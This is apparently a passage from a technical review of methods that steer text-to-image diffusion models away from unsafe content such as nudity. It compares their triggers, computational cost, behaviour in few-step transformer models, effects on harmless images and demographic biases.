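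NudeNet was trained on clear pictures, so it may misclassify the blurry estimates from the early steps. A provider that steers with NudeNet should also measure the results with another method, because the guidance may produce images that pass the detector without being safe. Na and colleagues checked their nudity results with a second classifier.

### Checking the prompt instead of the image

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which several of the earlier comparisons included, uses the text of the prompt to decide when to act. It turns each phrase in a list of unsafe phrases into a vector, and all weighted sums of these vectors form an unsafe subspace. It then leaves out each token of the user's prompt in turn, averages the vectors of the remaining tokens, and measures how far this average is from the subspace. If leaving out a token puts the average unusually far from the subspace,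 that token was pulling the prompt toward unsafe content.

"Unusually far" means more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens. SAFREE projects the unsafe part out of each such token's vector and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Because the test is relative, it flags nothing when every word contributes equally to the prompt's closeness to the subspace, even if the prompt is unsafe. It can also flag a word in a harmless prompt if that word's distance is more than 1% above the mean.

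The similarity between the original and the projected prompt then decides for how many steps the filtered text replaces the original:

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid here lies between 0.5 and 0.88, and after rounding the filter runs for five to nine steps. That is a narrow range for a mechanism Yoon and colleagues designed to stay close to the original model on safe prompts and filter harder on unsafe ones. The number of filtered steps also doesn't depend on the length of the run, so five steps are a tenth of a 50-step run but a quarter of a 20-step run.

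SAFREE also weakens some features of the latent image related to the flagged text during sampling, but it decides what to flag from the prompt alone. It therefore seems poorly suited to prompts like "japanese body", in which no single word is explicit.

### Finding the concept in the attention maps

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator's own cross-attention layers as a detector. The attention map for "nude person" should mark wherever a naked body is forming, but this doesn't work well with the ordinary word vectors. The map spread into the background, and in one picture it also marked a cat, presumably because a cat wears no clothes.

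Li and colleagues trained the word vectors and left the generator unchanged. They took five unsafe and three safe images, marked the exposed skin in the unsafe ones with a segmentation tool, and adjusted the vectors until the attention maps matched the markings at every noise level. They left out the highest-resolution attention layers, whose maps were too noisy. The safe images had empty markings, which trained the vectors not to respond to clothed people and animals. The resulting maps also worked on images outside this set.

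At each sampling step, the software compares the trained vectors with the current state of the image and treats attention values above 0.5 as a sign of nudity. It applies safety guidance only within the detected region, and the guidance is stronger where attention is higher and when the region is larger. In harmless pictures, such as one of a bare wall, only a few values exceed 0.5, so the guidance applies to little of the image. The detector also works on noisy images, so Li and colleagues argue that guidance can start early without a warm-up.

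This is the only one of these triggers that locates the concept in the image, which should help keep the rest of the picture intact. But because the guidance scales with area, it is weaker for a small exposed detail than for a full figure. Each new concept also needs its own set of images with the relevant pixels marked. That is easy enough for nudity, but it is hard to see which pixels to mark for harassment.

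### Choosing between suppressing, softening and releasing

The right response to a detected concept can still be unclear, especially when the unsafe part of an image overlaps with something the user legitimately wants. *Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC) describes a controller added to safe latent diffusion or SAFREE that chooses at every step whether to apply a direct correction, a softened one, or none.

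The controller chooses a correction using two directions that it computes from the noise predictions, one for the unsafe content and one for the content to preserve. It uses cosines to measure how well each possible correction matches the unsafe evidence, how compatible it is with the content to preserve, and how much it overlaps with that content. It discards corrections that fail fixed limits on compatibility, overlap or the area they affect, then picks the remaining one that best matches the unsafe evidence. If none is left, it releases the step.

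Softening works much like Perp-Neg. If $v$ is the correction and $h$ the direction to preserve, the controller removes part of what the two share:

$$u = v - \gamma\,\frac{\langle v, h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

The factor $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the overlap grows toward its limit of 0.56. For safe latent diffusion, the controller then multiplies the correction by between 0.98 and 1.28. This range is narrow, so most of the adaptation comes from the choice of response and direction. In the late steps, the correction fades to as little as 15% of its strength.

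DSC is better at choosing a suitable correction than at leaving harmless images alone. Even under "release", the underlying safeguard still takes its normal step, so any effect it has on harmless images remains. None of the three limits depends on how strong the unsafe evidence is. The controller uses that evidence only to rank the corrections that pass, so it can add a correction to an image with nothing unsafe in it.

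Each of the five stages seems to matter. On MMA-Diffusion with SAFREE, replacing any one of them with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the attack success rate from 17% to between 39% and 49%. However, the paper came without code and describes the candidate corrections only in general terms, so other developers may find it hard to reproduce.

### How much computation the checks add

The times below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choi and colleagues timed DNG, CRG and SAFREE on the same hardware. An unguided image took 3.20 seconds on it, and a plain negative prompt took no longer. Na and colleagues timed their own method on batches of four images and also measured SAFREE, with almost the same result.

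| Method | Trigger | What it changes | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNG | Distance of the new image from two predicted means | Weight of the negative term | 51% |
| CRG | Noise predictions, past and current | Weight of the negative term | 50% |
| Na and colleagues' method | Classifier on the estimated image | Prompt's text vectors | 51% to 222% |
| SAFREE | Prompt's closeness to unsafe phrases | Prompt's text vectors and some latent features | 46% |
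| Detect-and-Guide | Attention maps of trained word vectors | Strength and region of the negative term | About one more noise prediction per step |
| DSC | Agreement between directions | Correction on top of another safeguard | 3% on top of SAFREE |

The third noise prediction accounts for nearly all the time that DNG and CRG add. Safe latent diffusion also needs this prediction, so a provider already using that method could switch to CRG with almost no increase in generation time. CRG takes 4.80 seconds per image for one concept and 6.42 seconds for two.

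The classifier method is the most demanding because computing its gradient requires working backward through the detector, the image decoder and the denoising network. It used 45.4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 8.2 GB for the unguided model and 13.6 GB for SAFREE. Storing numbers at half precision cut this to 22.8 GB with almost no loss of safety and, in the fastest setting, reduced the time per batch from 23.9 to 14.0 seconds.

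Guidance that acts only when needed doesn't necessarily save computation on safe images. CRG has to predict the noise for the unsafe concept at every step to compute the weight, even if the weight is zero, so a picture of a mountain takes as long as a picture that needs correcting. The classifier method can skip the gradient when the estimated image looks safe.

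## Using it in few-step and transformer models

Ordinary negative prompting needs two noise predictions at every step, but many newer generators make only one. Developers usually build few-step models by distillation, training a student model to do in one to eight steps what a slower teacher does in 25 or more. Examples include FLUX.1-schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and SDXL-Lightning. The student typically also learns the effect of classifier-free guidance, so it follows the prompt without an empty-prompt prediction. FLUX.1-dev still takes 25 to 50 steps, but its developers also distilled the guidance into a single prediction. Software runs all these models as if the guidance scale were 1, so it ignores negative prompts.

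### Why a second prediction doesn't fix it

A developer can still run the network a second time with the negative prompt and subtract. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain why this fails by rewriting guidance in terms of the estimated finished image:

$$\hat x_0 = \hat x_0(n) + s\,\big(\hat x_0(p) - \hat x_0(n)\big)$$

Over many steps, the two early estimates are blurry and similar, and later steps can repair small errors. In a few-step model, each estimate is already close to a finished picture, and the two pictures can differ completely. Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. At $s = 2.8$ the formula gives 0.2 + 2.8 × 0.6 = 1.88, far out of range. Guo and Du show the result in *VSF*, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, run with "lake" as the negative prompt, four steps and a scale of 2.8,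 kept the lake and drew oversaturated trees.

The small number of steps seems to do more harm than the distilled guidance. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) forced classifier-free guidance on both kinds of FLUX model. In FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps, the share of images without the unwanted object rose from 14% to 71%, while quality fell from 4.7 to 3.9 out of 5. In FLUX.1-schnell with four steps, the share rose only from 25% to 31%, and quality fell from 4.5 to 2.5.

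Other safeguards also become less effective. Choi and Yoon (2026) note in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that a window covering the first fifth of the run, as in Safety-Guided Flow, contains no steps when the run has only four. SAFREE edits the vectors of individual words, but FLUX uses the language model T5 as an encoder, and T5 spreads a word's meaning over its neighbours. Removing the unsafe part of one word's vector therefore leaves much of the meaning in place.

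### Which models accept a negative prompt

Models that still run classifier-free guidance, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, accept a negative prompt in the usual way. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator had no negative prompt parameter when Guo and Du tested it in 2025, so they added "but with no" and the unwanted item to the prompt.

The NegGenBench test set has 200 prompts that each ask for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o left the part out in 70.5% of its images. Qwen-Image did so in 19.0% with a negative prompt and in 10.0% with the exclusion written into the main prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo reached 19.5% without any negative guidance. Whether a model has a negative-prompt field is therefore a poor guide to how well it leaves things out.

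GPT-4o's result seems surprisingly good, given that Gautam and colleagues found that a later OpenAI model handled negation poorly. GPT-4o may have done well partly because many NegGenBench prompts also hint at the absence with positive words, such as "empty" or "exposed".

### Guidance inside the attention layers

Three of the substitutes move the subtraction from the network's output into its attention layers. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are diffusion transformers. They divide the latent image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called an image token, and process image tokens and text tokens together in one sequence. Each token supplies a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys, converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values with those shares:

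$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Let $Z^+$ be this output for the user's prompt and $Z^-$ the output for the negative prompt. Changing $Z$ is gentler than changing the final prediction, plausibly because the remaining layers can still turn the altered features into a coherent picture. A 2024 method called NASA used $Z^+ - \alpha Z^-$, but Chen and colleagues found that it still broke images in FLUX.1-schnell, even at low strength, because nothing kept the result within the range that later layers normally receive.

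### Normalized Attention Guidance

Chen and colleagues' own method, NAG, extrapolates away from the negative prompt and then limits the result in two ways:

$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-), \qquad \hat Z = \frac{\min(R,\tau)}{R}\,\tilde Z, \qquad Z^{\text{NAG}} = \alpha \hat Z + (1-\alpha)\,Z^+$$

Here $R$ is the sum of the absolute values in $\tilde Z$ divided by the same sum for $Z^+$. The software computes $R$ separately for each token. The defaults for FLUX are $\phi = 4$, $\tau = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.25$.

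As an invented example, if the features are $Z^+ = (2, 1)$ and $Z^- = (1, -1)$, extrapolation gives $(2, 1) + 4 \times (1, 2) = (6, 9)$. The size of this vector is 15, five times that of $Z^+$, so the cap of 2.5 halves the vector to $(3, 4.5)$. Blending a quarter of that with three quarters of $Z^+$ gives $(2.25, 1.875)$.

With these defaults, the final size cannot exceed 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 = 1.375 times the original. This makes NAG stable but also limits how strong its guidance can be. When Guo and Du retuned NAG for removing objects, they chose $\tau = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which raises the limit to 3 times the original.

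Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether NAG improves pictures, using "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt for 5,000 COCO captions. In FLUX.1-schnell with four steps, the CLIP score rose from 31.4 to 32.0 and the FID fell from 25.47 to 24.46. These results show that NAG doesn't damage images, but they don't measure how well it removes unwanted content. A small user study came closer to measuring that, with sixteen prompt pairs such as a pet that should not be a cat. In a four-step version of SDXL, people preferred NAG to NASA for following both prompts by 46 percentage points.

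Applying NAG only to the first of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps gave practically the same scores as applying it to all four, and cut the added time from 78% to 40%. Since the negative prompt only concerned image quality, this result doesn't show that one step is enough to remove an object.

### Value Sign Flip

NAG uses one strength everywhere. Value Sign Flip, which *VSF* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, lets the attention shares set the strength. It puts the tokens of both prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

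$$Z^{\text{VSF}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K^+ \oplus K^-)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\big(V^+ \oplus -\alpha V^-\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means placing one list of tokens after the other. If $W$ is the share of a position's attention that goes to the user's prompt, the formula equals

$$Z^{\text{VSF}} = W\,Z^+ - \alpha\,(1-W)\,Z^-$$

At $\alpha = 3.3$, a position that gives a tenth of its attention to the negative prompt gets $0.9\,Z^+ - 0.33\,Z^-$, and one that splits its attention evenly gets $0.5\,Z^+ - 1.65\,Z^-$. Relative to the prompt term, the subtraction grows with $(1-W)/W$, where $W$ is the share of attention given to the prompt. This ratio has the same form as the posterior odds in the exact rule from Koulischer and colleagues. The attention share varies with the position, layer and step, but it isn't a probability that the concept is present.

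The keys keep their sign because image tokens must attend to the unwanted concept before the reversed values can cancel it. When Guo and Du reversed the whole text vector instead, the negative prompt had almost no effect.

Diffusion transformers need one more change, because text tokens also attend to one another and would be corrupted by the reversed values. Guo and Du keep two copies of the negative prompt. The ordinary copy attends to the image and passes through the layers as usual, while only image tokens can attend to the reversed copy. They also remove the padding tokens that fill up a short prompt, because reversing those harmed the images.

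The main experiment ran NegGenBench on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with two seeds per prompt, and a language model that can read images judged the results.

| Method | Part left out | Main object present | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, default | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| NAG, retuned | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
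| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |

Ordinary guidance in a 28-step model succeeded only 30.0% of the time, so the task is hard for every method. Even the strong setting failed almost half the time, and one prompt for a house without a roof still produced one with a roof.

### Orthogonal Negative Guidance

Ko and colleagues apply the idea behind Perp-Neg to attention features. They subtract only the part of the negative prompt's output at right angles to the user's prompt:

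$$\hat Z^+ = Z^+ - \alpha\left(Z^- - \frac{\langle Z^-, Z^+\rangle}{\lVert Z^+\rVert^2}\,Z^+\right)$$

Here $Z$ covers only what image tokens receive from text tokens, and what they receive from one another is unchanged. The negative prompt also shares the main run's image features, so both outputs refer to the same partly generated image. Without this sharing, a faint lamppost or handbag shape could appear where the object should have been absent. The image broke down before the object disappeared when the right-angle step was left out.

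Their test set contains 200 prompts for which FLUX.1-dev tends to add an unrequested object, such as a bathtub for the prompt "a bathroom". That object is the negative prompt. An image-reading model judged whether the object was absent, and its judgments matched people's on 91% of 120 sampled images. Quality is scored from 1 to 5.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev, object absent | Quality | FLUX.1-schnell, object absent | Quality |
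|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 14.4% | 4.73 | 24.5% | 4.48 |
| "without" in the prompt | 3.9% | 4.77 | 4.1% | 4.51 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 71.1% | 3.91 | 31.4% | 2.46 |
| NASA | 66.6% | 4.29 | 66.4% | 4.07 |
| NAG | 66.6% | 4.66 | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| Value Sign Flip | 41.0% | 3.90 | 26.6% | 4.16 |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 86.9% | 4.63 | 85.3% | 4.39 |
| Editing afterwards with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.72 | 71.6% | 4.55 |

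Value Sign Flip comes far behind NAG here, but it beat NAG in Guo and Du's test. Each team's own method came first in its own test. The tests also used different models and tasks, and leaving a bathtub out of a bathroom is easier than leaving the wheels off a bicycle. Guo and Du also found that FLUX.1-schnell needed an extra step, in which they exaggerate the negative prompt's text vectors before they enter the network. With this step, Value Sign Flip raised the share of successful NegGenBench images in that model from 22% to 41%. Because the two tests conflict, it is unclear whether Value Sign Flip or NAG is better. Orthogonal Negative Guidance has the best numbers so far, but they come only from its designers.

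### Time and memory

Ko and colleagues timed the methods on FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps, and generating an unguided image took 25.6 seconds on an A6000 GPU. Guo and Du timed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with eight steps on an A100, and generating an unguided image took 2.14 seconds and used 28.49 GB of memory.

| Method | Added time, FLUX.1-dev | Added time, SD 3.5 Large Turbo | Added memory, SD 3.5 Large Turbo |
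|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 97% | about 100% (estimate) | not measured |
| NASA | 87% | 35% | 0.01 GB |
| NAG | 76% | 39% | 0.01 GB |
| Value Sign Flip | 15% | 40% | 0.04 GB |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 83% | not measured | not measured |

Memory is hardly an issue for the methods that Guo and Du measured, but the time they add depends on the design of the network. In FLUX, NAG has to repeat most of the work in each block, so it saves little time compared with a full second prediction. In models with separate cross-attention layers, it repeats only those layers. In SANA, one such model, it added 13% to the time per step, compared with 90% for classifier-free guidance. Value Sign Flip only makes the sequence slightly longer. The 40% it added on Stable Diffusion comes mostly from attention software that handles its masks slowly.

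### When the prompt asks for the unwanted thing

In Ko and colleagues' test, the user never asked for the object that the guidance had to remove. A safety filter also has to handle users who ask for the content it is meant to block. If the prompt and the negative prompt are identical, $Z^+ = Z^-$, so NAG's difference and the perpendicular component in Orthogonal Negative Guidance are both zero. Both methods then leave the model to draw what the user typed.

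When the same word appears in both the prompt and the negative prompt, Value Sign Flip splits attention about evenly between the two copies, and the reversed half outweighs the other. Guo and Du used this to make abstract art by entering "car" in both prompts, which produced a half-cancelled but still recognisable car. Value Sign Flip offers more resistance than the other two methods, but a half-cancelled nude might still be unacceptable.

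None of the three papers measures nudity or violence, so their removal rates for bathtubs and bicycle wheels can't replace a safety test.

### Editing the velocity to suppress unsafe content

Choi and Yoon did test unsafe content in few-step models. Their method, VESFlow, uses no negative prompt. It works on models that predict a velocity $v$, for which the estimate of the finished image is $\bar x = x_t - t\,v$, with $t$ running from 1 (pure noise) to 0. They ask what the velocity would be if the model knew that the final image was safe. By Bayes' rule, the change is

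$$\tilde v - v = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla \log p(\text{safe} \mid x_t, c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt. A classifier $g$ estimates the probability that $\bar x$ is unsafe, which leads to the correction

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar x)}{1 - g(\bar x)}$$

The sampler adds a multiple of $\Delta v$ to the velocity. Since $\nabla g/(1-g)$ equals $\frac{g}{1-g}\nabla \log g$, the weight on $\nabla \log g$ is again the posterior odds, here from a classifier. The software takes the gradient with respect to the estimated image, so it doesn't have to backpropagate through the generator.

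The factor $t/(1-t)$ is infinite at the first step, where $t = 1$, so Choi and Yoon cap it at about 17 or 50, depending on the setting. With four evenly spaced steps, the factor is about 3 at the second step. The correction is therefore applied almost entirely at the first step, and skipping that step raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 15.2% to 26.6% in the four-step model. The derivation for that model also assumes that the correction changes slowly within a step, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep drop in the factor. In practice, the cap is a value to tune by experiment.

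The experiments used FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX.1-dev, with eight steps, and a four-step MeanFlow model distilled from it. A MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over a whole step. The experiments used one detector to steer the images away from nudity and a different one, NudeNet, to evaluate them. The table shows attack success rates. Differential Vector Erasure is a 2026 method that steers from an unwanted concept toward a harmless one, such as from "nudity" to "dressed".

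| Method | FLUX.1-lite: Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | MeanFlow: Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| SAFREE | 64.6% | 66.2% | 87.2% | 57.0% | 34.0% | 81.6% |
| Na and colleagues' method | 65.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 76.0% |
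| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% |
| VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% |

Methods that work well in Stable Diffusion 1.4 do very little here, even though Choi and Yoon retuned their strength and, where it helped, let them act over the whole run. Safety-Guided Flow is also hindered because its code adds fresh noise at every step, and a short run has few steps left to remove it. A version without that noise lowered its first figure to 60.8%, slightly below the figure with no guidance. Differential Vector Erasure beats VESFlow on violence in FLUX.1-lite, but in the examples it often erased the rest of the request as well and drew an unrelated outdoor scene.

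VESFlow is much weaker against violence than against nudity, probably in part because no good open violence detector existed and Choi and Yoon had to train one. Each additional type of harm needs its own classifier. Choi and Yoon also generated their images with one fixed seed. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which compares the safety of few-step models with that of their teachers, counts a prompt as a failure if any of five images is unsafe. VESFlow's failure rates would probably be higher by that stricter standard.

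FLUX.1-lite took 0.95 seconds to generate an image without guidance and 2.16 seconds with VESFlow. To save time on harmless requests, Choi and Yoon first compare the prompt with a list of unsafe words and run the correction only if the similarity exceeds 0.3. With this filter, the average time on their 20 timing prompts was 0.96 seconds, and image quality on COCO captions stayed the same.

Like any prompt screening, the filter can miss prompts that sound harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6% to 54.4%. A provider worried about such prompts can switch the filter off, but this takes longer and slightly worsens FID on harmless captions (63.6 instead of 62.1).

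## Checking what happens to harmless images

A provider that leaves safety guidance on for every user applies it mostly to harmless requests. If one prompt in a hundred would lead to an unsafe image, the other 99 get only the side effects.

Guidance can leave visible artefacts, such as the saturated colours and blur that DNG produced at a high temperature. It can leave out something the user asked for. It can also alter an image that needed no correction, even if the result is no worse. Over many images it can reduce variety, for example by drawing nearly every beach without people. And it can suppress legitimate subjects that resemble the unsafe concept, such as artistic nudes or medical pictures. The usual scores, FID and CLIP, barely reflect this last problem because researchers compute them on captions of everyday photographs.

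### When FID and users disagree

To measure the side effects of safe latent diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues computed FID against real photographs, using 30,000 COCO captions. They also showed people pairs of images, one with guidance and one without, for prompts from DrawBench, a set written for comparing image generators. The last two columns give the share of answers that rated the guided image as equal or better.

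| Setting | FID | Image quality | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 14.43 | | |
| Weak | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

FID rises by 30% from the unguided model to Max, while the ratings stay flat. Both results can be right because FID compares whole sets of images. It gets worse if guidance makes the set less varied or shifts its style, even when every picture looks fine. A person who sees one pair at a time can't notice either change. People may also prefer a picture that looks less like a photograph, and the two tests used different prompts.

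Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer the guided images, but the percentages don't establish this because they include ties. Under the Max setting, 36.4% of the answers rated the guided image as worse. If more than 27.2% of the answers were ties, the guided image was rated worse more often than better. The study is good evidence against a large loss of quality, but it doesn't show a gain.

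### Why FID values from different papers don't compare

Choi and colleagues report an FID of 62.59 for safe latent diffusion under Max, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is more than three times the earlier 18.76, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues used the unguided model's own images as the reference set instead of photographs, and only 1,000 captions instead of 30,000. The smaller set also raises the score, because the standard version of FID describes each image with 2,048 numbers, and 1,000 images are too few to estimate how those numbers vary together.

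Comparing a model with its own earlier output is also common in work on weight editing. *GEM* (2026), for example, uses FID this way to check how well an edited model keeps its original behaviour.

These are the results of Choi and colleagues for three models, with guidance set up against nudity.

| Method | SD 1.4: FID | CLIP | SDXL: FID | CLIP | SD 3: FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | reference | 31.10 | reference | 32.13 | reference | 31.90 |
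| Safe latent diffusion, Max | 62.59 | 29.31 | not tested | | not tested | |
| SAFREE | 55.79 | 31.11 | 55.12 | 31.77 | 37.13 | 32.05 |
| Negative prompt | 51.74 | 30.49 | 44.81 | 31.71 | 35.83 | 31.72 |
| DNG | 55.97 | 30.79 | 50.34 | 31.52 | 34.06 | 31.78 |
| CRG | 36.05 | 30.85 | 44.77 | 32.07 | 35.46 | 31.78 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CRG changes harmless images much less than the other methods. This was also true on PartiPrompts, a more varied set of 1,632 prompts, where CRG had an FID of 25.08, compared with 40.93 for a negative prompt. But on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, its FID is nearly the same as a plain negative prompt's. CRG still suppresses more nudity on those models, so it remains the better choice, but its advantage on harmless images may be specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of the three.

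An FID in the fifties is also less alarming than it looks, because much of it seems to come from the small sample and from the sampler drawing a different but equally good picture, which a tiny change in the early steps can cause. At one setting, DNG barely reduced unsafe output on Stable Diffusion 1.4, letting through 88% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts compared with 95% for the unguided model, yet its FID was 52.94. At a setting strong enough to cut that rate to 8%, the FID was only 57.25.

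The choice of sampler also affects FID. When Choi and colleagues switched from a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step to one that doesn't, CRG's FID fell from 36.05 to 17.57, and the negative prompt's fell from 51.74 to 45.54.

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports an FID of 25.04 for the unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4, not 14.43, and 36.47 for safe latent diffusion. Because the unguided model's score varies between papers, FID values are useful only for comparing methods within one table. Adding the paper's controller to SAFREE gives 20.95, which is better than the unguided model's score. The guidance has evidently made the images more like the reference set rather than leaving them unchanged.

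### How settings trade safety for fidelity

Any method can appear to leave harmless images unchanged if its settings are weak enough, so a measurement of side effects is of little use without a measurement of suppression at the same settings. Choi and colleagues varied CRG's presence threshold and its multiplier on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Threshold | Multiplier | MMA-Diffusion attack success rate | FID on harmless captions |
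|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.8 | 21.4% | 31.16 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 36.05 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 7.9% | 52.05 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 41.7% | 32.47 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 8.3% | 40.43 |

With the threshold at 0, CRG changes harmless images as much as a plain negative prompt does. Raising the multiplier to 2.2 instead of lowering the threshold gives nearly the same protection and changes harmless images much less, presumably because many of them never exceed the threshold. A developer who needs more suppression should therefore try raising the multiplier before lowering the threshold. Both adjustments reduce the CLIP score by a similar amount, though.

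Covering more harms also increases the side effects. CRG's FID was 36.05 with a correction for nudity, 37.63 with one for violence, and 43.15 with both.

### Does the guidance switch itself off?

A more direct test is to give the sampler a negative prompt that has nothing to do with the picture. Koulischer and colleagues did this in their small test of DNG on Stable Diffusion 2. For each of five prompts, such as "English breakfast", they generated three images from the same starting noise: one without negative guidance, one with a related negative prompt ("an egg"), and one with an unrelated negative prompt ("the view of a skyline"). They then measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each guided image and the unguided one.

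The similarity should stay at 1 for the skyline, because there is nothing to remove, and fall for the egg as the guidance gets stronger. Koulischer and colleagues averaged the results over 32 images at each of several strengths and plotted the two similarities against each other. This makes the comparison fair by showing how much unnecessary change each method causes for a given amount of intended change. In the egg test, DNG changed the images as much as a negative prompt did, but in the skyline test it hardly changed them at all.

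Unnecessary change in harmless images is only indirect evidence of lost variety. Guidance can change every picture in a set of breakfast images and leave the set as varied as before. To measure variety directly, a developer can generate many images from one prompt, with and without guidance, and compare the average distance between images in each set.

To test a safety method on harmless images, a developer can pair the real list of unsafe terms with prompts such as "a bowl of fruit". CLIP similarity is a fairly insensitive measure here, since an extra tea cup barely changes it. The share of images that stay identical to their unguided versions is a stricter measure, and computing it requires no model. A method that switches off completely on harmless prompts will leave every image unchanged, while a constant negative prompt will alter practically all of them.

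### Removing one artist and keeping four

The skyline test uses a concept unrelated to the one being removed. Keeping closely related concepts is harder. Choi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by removing Van Gogh's style while trying to keep those of Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio and Rembrandt. GPT-4o and 30 people matched the images to artists on a list. The table shows how often they recognised the intended style.

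| Method | Van Gogh, GPT-4o | Other four, GPT-4o | Van Gogh, people | Other four, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 80% | 90% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 74% | 41.8% | 81.4% |
| Negative prompt | 40% | 74% | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| DNG | 15% | 70% | 30.4% | 72.4% |
| CRG | 10% | 78% | 25.9% | 82.0% |

According to both GPT-4o and the human judges, CRG removed the most of Van Gogh's style and kept the most of the other artists' styles. People picked Van Gogh 25.9% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five artists. GPT-4o recognised the other artists clearly less often under every method, while people noticed a loss only with DNG. Choosing from a short list can hide partial damage, because a weak imitation of Rembrandt still looks more like Rembrandt than like Warhol.

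The ranking also depends somewhat on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, DNG's images showed less Van Gogh than CRG's, but CRG still kept far more of the other styles. If the 100 prompts were split evenly among the artists, one image changes the Van Gogh figure by five percentage points, so small gaps aren't reliable.

When Choi and colleagues used CRG to remove Brad Pitt from SDXL, GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised him in any image, but its recognition of four other actors fell from 93% to 76%. Qwen3-VL, another model that can read images, still recognised him in 25% of the images, and its recognition of the other actors barely fell. Results from one automatic judge are therefore weak evidence that a method removes only its target.

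### Women, ethnic groups and art

Safety guidance relies on what the model has learned about words like "nudity", and that knowledge is uneven. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that almost every weight-editing method it compared suppressed female nudity more than male nudity. It attributes this to Stable Diffusion mostly drawing women when given the prompt "nudity". Negative guidance subtracts the same model's prediction for the same word, so it probably also suppresses male nudity less well. It may also push harmless pictures away from women in general, but nobody seems to have measured that. However, safe latent diffusion narrowed the gap between countries in the "[country] body" test, so guidance can also reduce an existing bias.

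Detectors can add their own bias. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) describes a test in which Stable Diffusion generated images from 4,614 captions and its built-in safety checker screened them. Images were clearly more likely to be flagged when their captions came from photographs showing women, while age, skin tone and ethnicity made no prominent difference. It is unclear from the data whether the generator produced more explicit images of women or the checker judged them more strictly. A developer who tunes guidance with such a checker could apply more of it to images of women than necessary.

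Guidance that acts only when it detects the concept may also affect some people more than others. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images of people with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model trained only on images considered safe for work. Sixty people from the UK rated 1,200 of the generated images. Prompts with traits that a language model had listed as negative, such as "a wide nose", led to more sexualised images, whatever the person's gender. An adaptive method would presumably intervene more often on these prompts, and so alter more images of people with these features.

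Dinkar and colleagues also criticise the negative prompts, such as "ugly", "disfigured" and "missing limbs", that developers recommend for better-looking pictures. Users add these terms to prevent badly drawn bodies, but the terms may also make it harder to generate a portrait of an amputee. The study didn't measure how strong this effect is.

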